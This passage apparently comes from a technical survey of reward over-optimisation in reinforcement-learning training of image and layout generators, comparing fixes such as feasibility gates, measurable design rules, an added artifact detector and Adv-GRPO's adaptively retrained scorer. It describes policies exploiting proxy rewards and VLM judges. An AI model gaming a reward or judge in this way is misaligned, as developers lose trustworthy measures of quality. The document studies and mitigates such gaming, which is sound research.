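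−‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²·dt)

where Δμ is the change in the generator's predicted next picture, σ the noise level and dt the length of the step. The result is never positive, so ρ tends to stay below 1. Images with a positive advantage then rarely reach the upper limit of 1 + ε, and nothing restrains the updates that favour them.

The repair removes this bias and evens out the size of the updates across steps. With text rendering as the reward, text accuracy after 480 steps was almost the same without the repair (0.94) as with it (0.93). However, the average of the three outside scorers was 88% of the original model's level without the repair and 99% with it. The repair adds little overhead because it only changes how the algorithm calculates updates. It applies to generators of this type, not to policies that write code, and according to the paper it can't correct flaws in the reward itself.

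Early stopping needs no change to the algorithm. In the medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, stopping at the peak would have kept a held-out score of 31.2%, compared with an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. In a second run, on science questions, the figures were 67.5% and 50.4%. But the developer has to save copies of the policy and regularly compute held-out scores. Stopping because of one harmful habit also ends any learning that was still useful, and it leaves in place any bad habits the policy acquired before the peak. The highest held-out score is partly due to chance, so the copy with that score needs a fresh measurement of its quality.

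### Gates

A gate can prevent a high score for looks from making up for a broken product. Yang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Design-MLLM* (a different team from UI2Code^N's), applied this to room layouts. Software first calculates a feasibility score from overlaps between objects, the width of walkways and expected relations, such as a nightstand near a bed. Only layouts that reach a threshold get credit for their looks:

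score = F + A, if the layout reaches the threshold
score = F − penalty, otherwise

F is the feasibility score and A is the aesthetic score, both rescaled to a common range. This system computes A from CLIP's comparison of an overhead picture with the request and from formulas for balance and colour, but a VLM judge could supply A instead.

In the full system, 0.58% of objects overlapped. Removing the feasibility part of the reward raised this to 10.2%, but removing the aesthetic part instead also raised it, to 8.5%, even though the feasibility checks were still in place. Yang and colleagues describe those layouts as physically valid, which doesn't fit the 8.5% overlap. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the gate than the first comparison suggests. In a separate study, 25 participants preferred the system's rooms to those of two other systems in 92% and 68% of comparisons, but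 this tested the whole system rather than the gate.

Overlaps also rose sharply when the weight on looks exceeded 0.8 (the usual weight is 0.5). A strict gate would have prevented this by rejecting every layout with an overlap. The gate used here tolerates small violations, so among the layouts that pass, better looks can outweigh a somewhat larger overlap.

Gates also lose influence to the judge as training goes on and failures become rarer, which is when over-optimisation is more likely. Suppose one page in a group of four fails to render and gets 0, while the judge gives the others 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The advantages are −1.70, 0.28, 0.57 and 0.85, so training makes even the lowest-scoring working page more likely. If all four work and score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the judge's scores alone determine which pages are discouraged.

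Choubey and colleagues protected the working parts of a page with a gate that gave a repair no reward if it worsened any other screened measurement. Deleting a faulty section was therefore never the easiest solution. The rate of such violations still reached 0.06 on kinds of damage that were absent from training.

The main difficulty with a gate is writing rules that reject bad outputs without rejecting unusual good ones. If a gate gives every failure the same score, the model also gets no training signal when all the rollouts fail. *Design-MLLM* avoids this by keeping F in the score of a failed layout, so a nearly workable room still scores higher than a hopeless one. Gates still miss any fault that no rule covers, such as the unsupported objects that became more common in ScenePilot's rooms.

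### Measurable design rules

Measurements can also replace the judge. In *GDB-Reward*, Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write prompts for an image generator, which stayed unchanged. Each training example was a finished design with a list of its texts, colours and components, and the prompt had to make the generator reproduce the design. The reward was a weighted average of measures such as the share of text that software could read back correctly, the distance between specified and actual colours, the number of components and the similarity to the original design. It also included scores from two models trained to rate general image quality.

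Training raised the combined score from 0.398 to 0.559 with the generator FLUX.1 and from 0.560 to 0.647 with the stronger FLUX.2. With FLUX.1, text accuracy rose from 0.446 to 0.643, a gain that users would notice. But all these results use the same measures as the reward.

Deganutti and colleagues therefore added a test that was not part of the reward. A VLM described each finished design's purpose, message, audience and tone, and GPT-5.5 rated how well the description matched what was intended. The average rating hardly changed for FLUX.1 (52.5 to 52.7) but fell from 65.0 to 61.6 for FLUX.2. The team concludes that training mostly preserved the designs' intent, because several measures of word overlap rose slightly. With only 100 test designs, the fall could be due to chance. It could also mean that the policy improved the colours and components but conveyed the message less well, which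 no part of the reward measured. The study had no human test that could show which explanation is right.

This approach needs a detailed specification for every request, so it works better for reproducing a company's template than for designing "a cheerful home page". It resists manipulation by persuasive text in the picture, because a colour distance doesn't depend on what the text says. The policy can still neglect anything that nobody has found a way to measure.

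Changing the weights is not a reliable fix. In a smaller experiment with 50 training designs, Deganutti and colleagues moved 90% of the weight onto text, colour and component counts. Colour accuracy improved slightly, but text accuracy and both component counts got worse.

### Adding a reward for a known defect

Another approach is to keep the existing reward and add a second one for the defect it misses. Hong and colleagues found that existing image rewards often failed to penalise distorted objects, and that combining a preference scorer with an object detector did not solve the problem. They then built ArtifactReward, which prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a yes-or-no question about whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" relative to that of "yes".

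ArtifactReward uses a VLM to detect image faults, with optimised instructions instead of retraining. A program started from a one-line question, collected labelled images that the VLM had judged wrongly, had a language model suggest improved wording, and kept the versions that best predicted the labels. This process needed only about 200 labelled images. The final instructions list faults such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and tell the VLM to ignore deliberate artistic effects. On the 202 pairs of clean and distorted images, ArtifactReward was correct 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the best existing reward. The 80% is too favourable if the pairs include images that the program used to choose the wording.

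Adding ArtifactReward to rewards that included HPS raised GPT-4o's grades for images' realism but lowered its grades for their attractiveness. Adding it to Grounding DINO alone raised both grades.

| Reward in training | Realism, 1B model | Aesthetics, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Aesthetics, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
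| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

With HPS and the smaller model, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58 while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Hong and colleagues regard the loss as an expected result of less exaggerated colours. If GPT-4o overrates strong colours as HPS does, people might not see any loss. If it doesn't, the developer has to decide how much beauty to give up for a more believable image, and can't work that out from GPT-4o's grades.

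The extra reward requires a set of labelled examples and another VLM call per image, and it covers only a defect that somebody has already noticed. ArtifactReward is also a proxy. It ranked the distorted image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a policy trained for long enough could learn to produce the distortions it misses.

### Rewards that change with the policy

Instead of adding a fixed reward for each new defect, Mao and colleagues update the reward as the policy changes. Their method, Adv-GRPO, starts with PickScore and a set of high-quality reference images, and compares the average score of the policy's images with that of the references. If the policy's average is higher, the method treats this as a sign of possible reward hacking and retrains part of PickScore to maximise

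average of log R(reference) + average of log(1 − R(generated))

where R is the scorer's output as a probability. The retrained scorer gives the references higher scores and the policy's current images lower ones, so a trick that worked before stops paying. The policy then trains on the updated scorer.

Adv-GRPO and *Flow-GRPO*'s method reached nearly the same final PickScore, at 22.78 and 22.82 respectively. But when twelve expert evaluators compared their images for 100 prompts, they preferred Adv-GRPO's for image quality 70.0% of the time. This is stronger evidence than most in this area because it comes from people and compares two training methods at almost equal proxy reward.

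Some of PickScore's bias remained. The evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's images to the original Stable Diffusion 3's for aesthetics 72.6% of the time, but image quality was worse. Mao and colleagues then replaced PickScore with a small classifier on top of DINO, which learned to tell reference images from generated ones. That version beat the original model on aesthetics, quality and fit with the prompt.

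The method requires references and repeated retraining of the scorer. Here, another image generator, Qwen-Image, produced eight references per prompt, though using as few as 200 gave similar results on a measure of how closely the images resembled the references. Retraining also changes what a given score means, so the developer can't track progress by the reward curve and needs a fixed held-out judge even more.

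The remaining risk is that training rewards resemblance to the references. With anime pictures as references, the same method taught the generator to draw in an anime style. If all the references come from one generator, the policy learns that generator's tendencies, including its faults. If the policy produces images that people like better than the references, the method can wrongly penalise them as reward hacking.

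Developers who use a closed VLM as the judge can't retrain it in this way, but they could revise its instructions whenever it starts to score the policy's pages above pages that people have preferred in a blinded comparison. Hong and colleagues automated a similar kind of revision.
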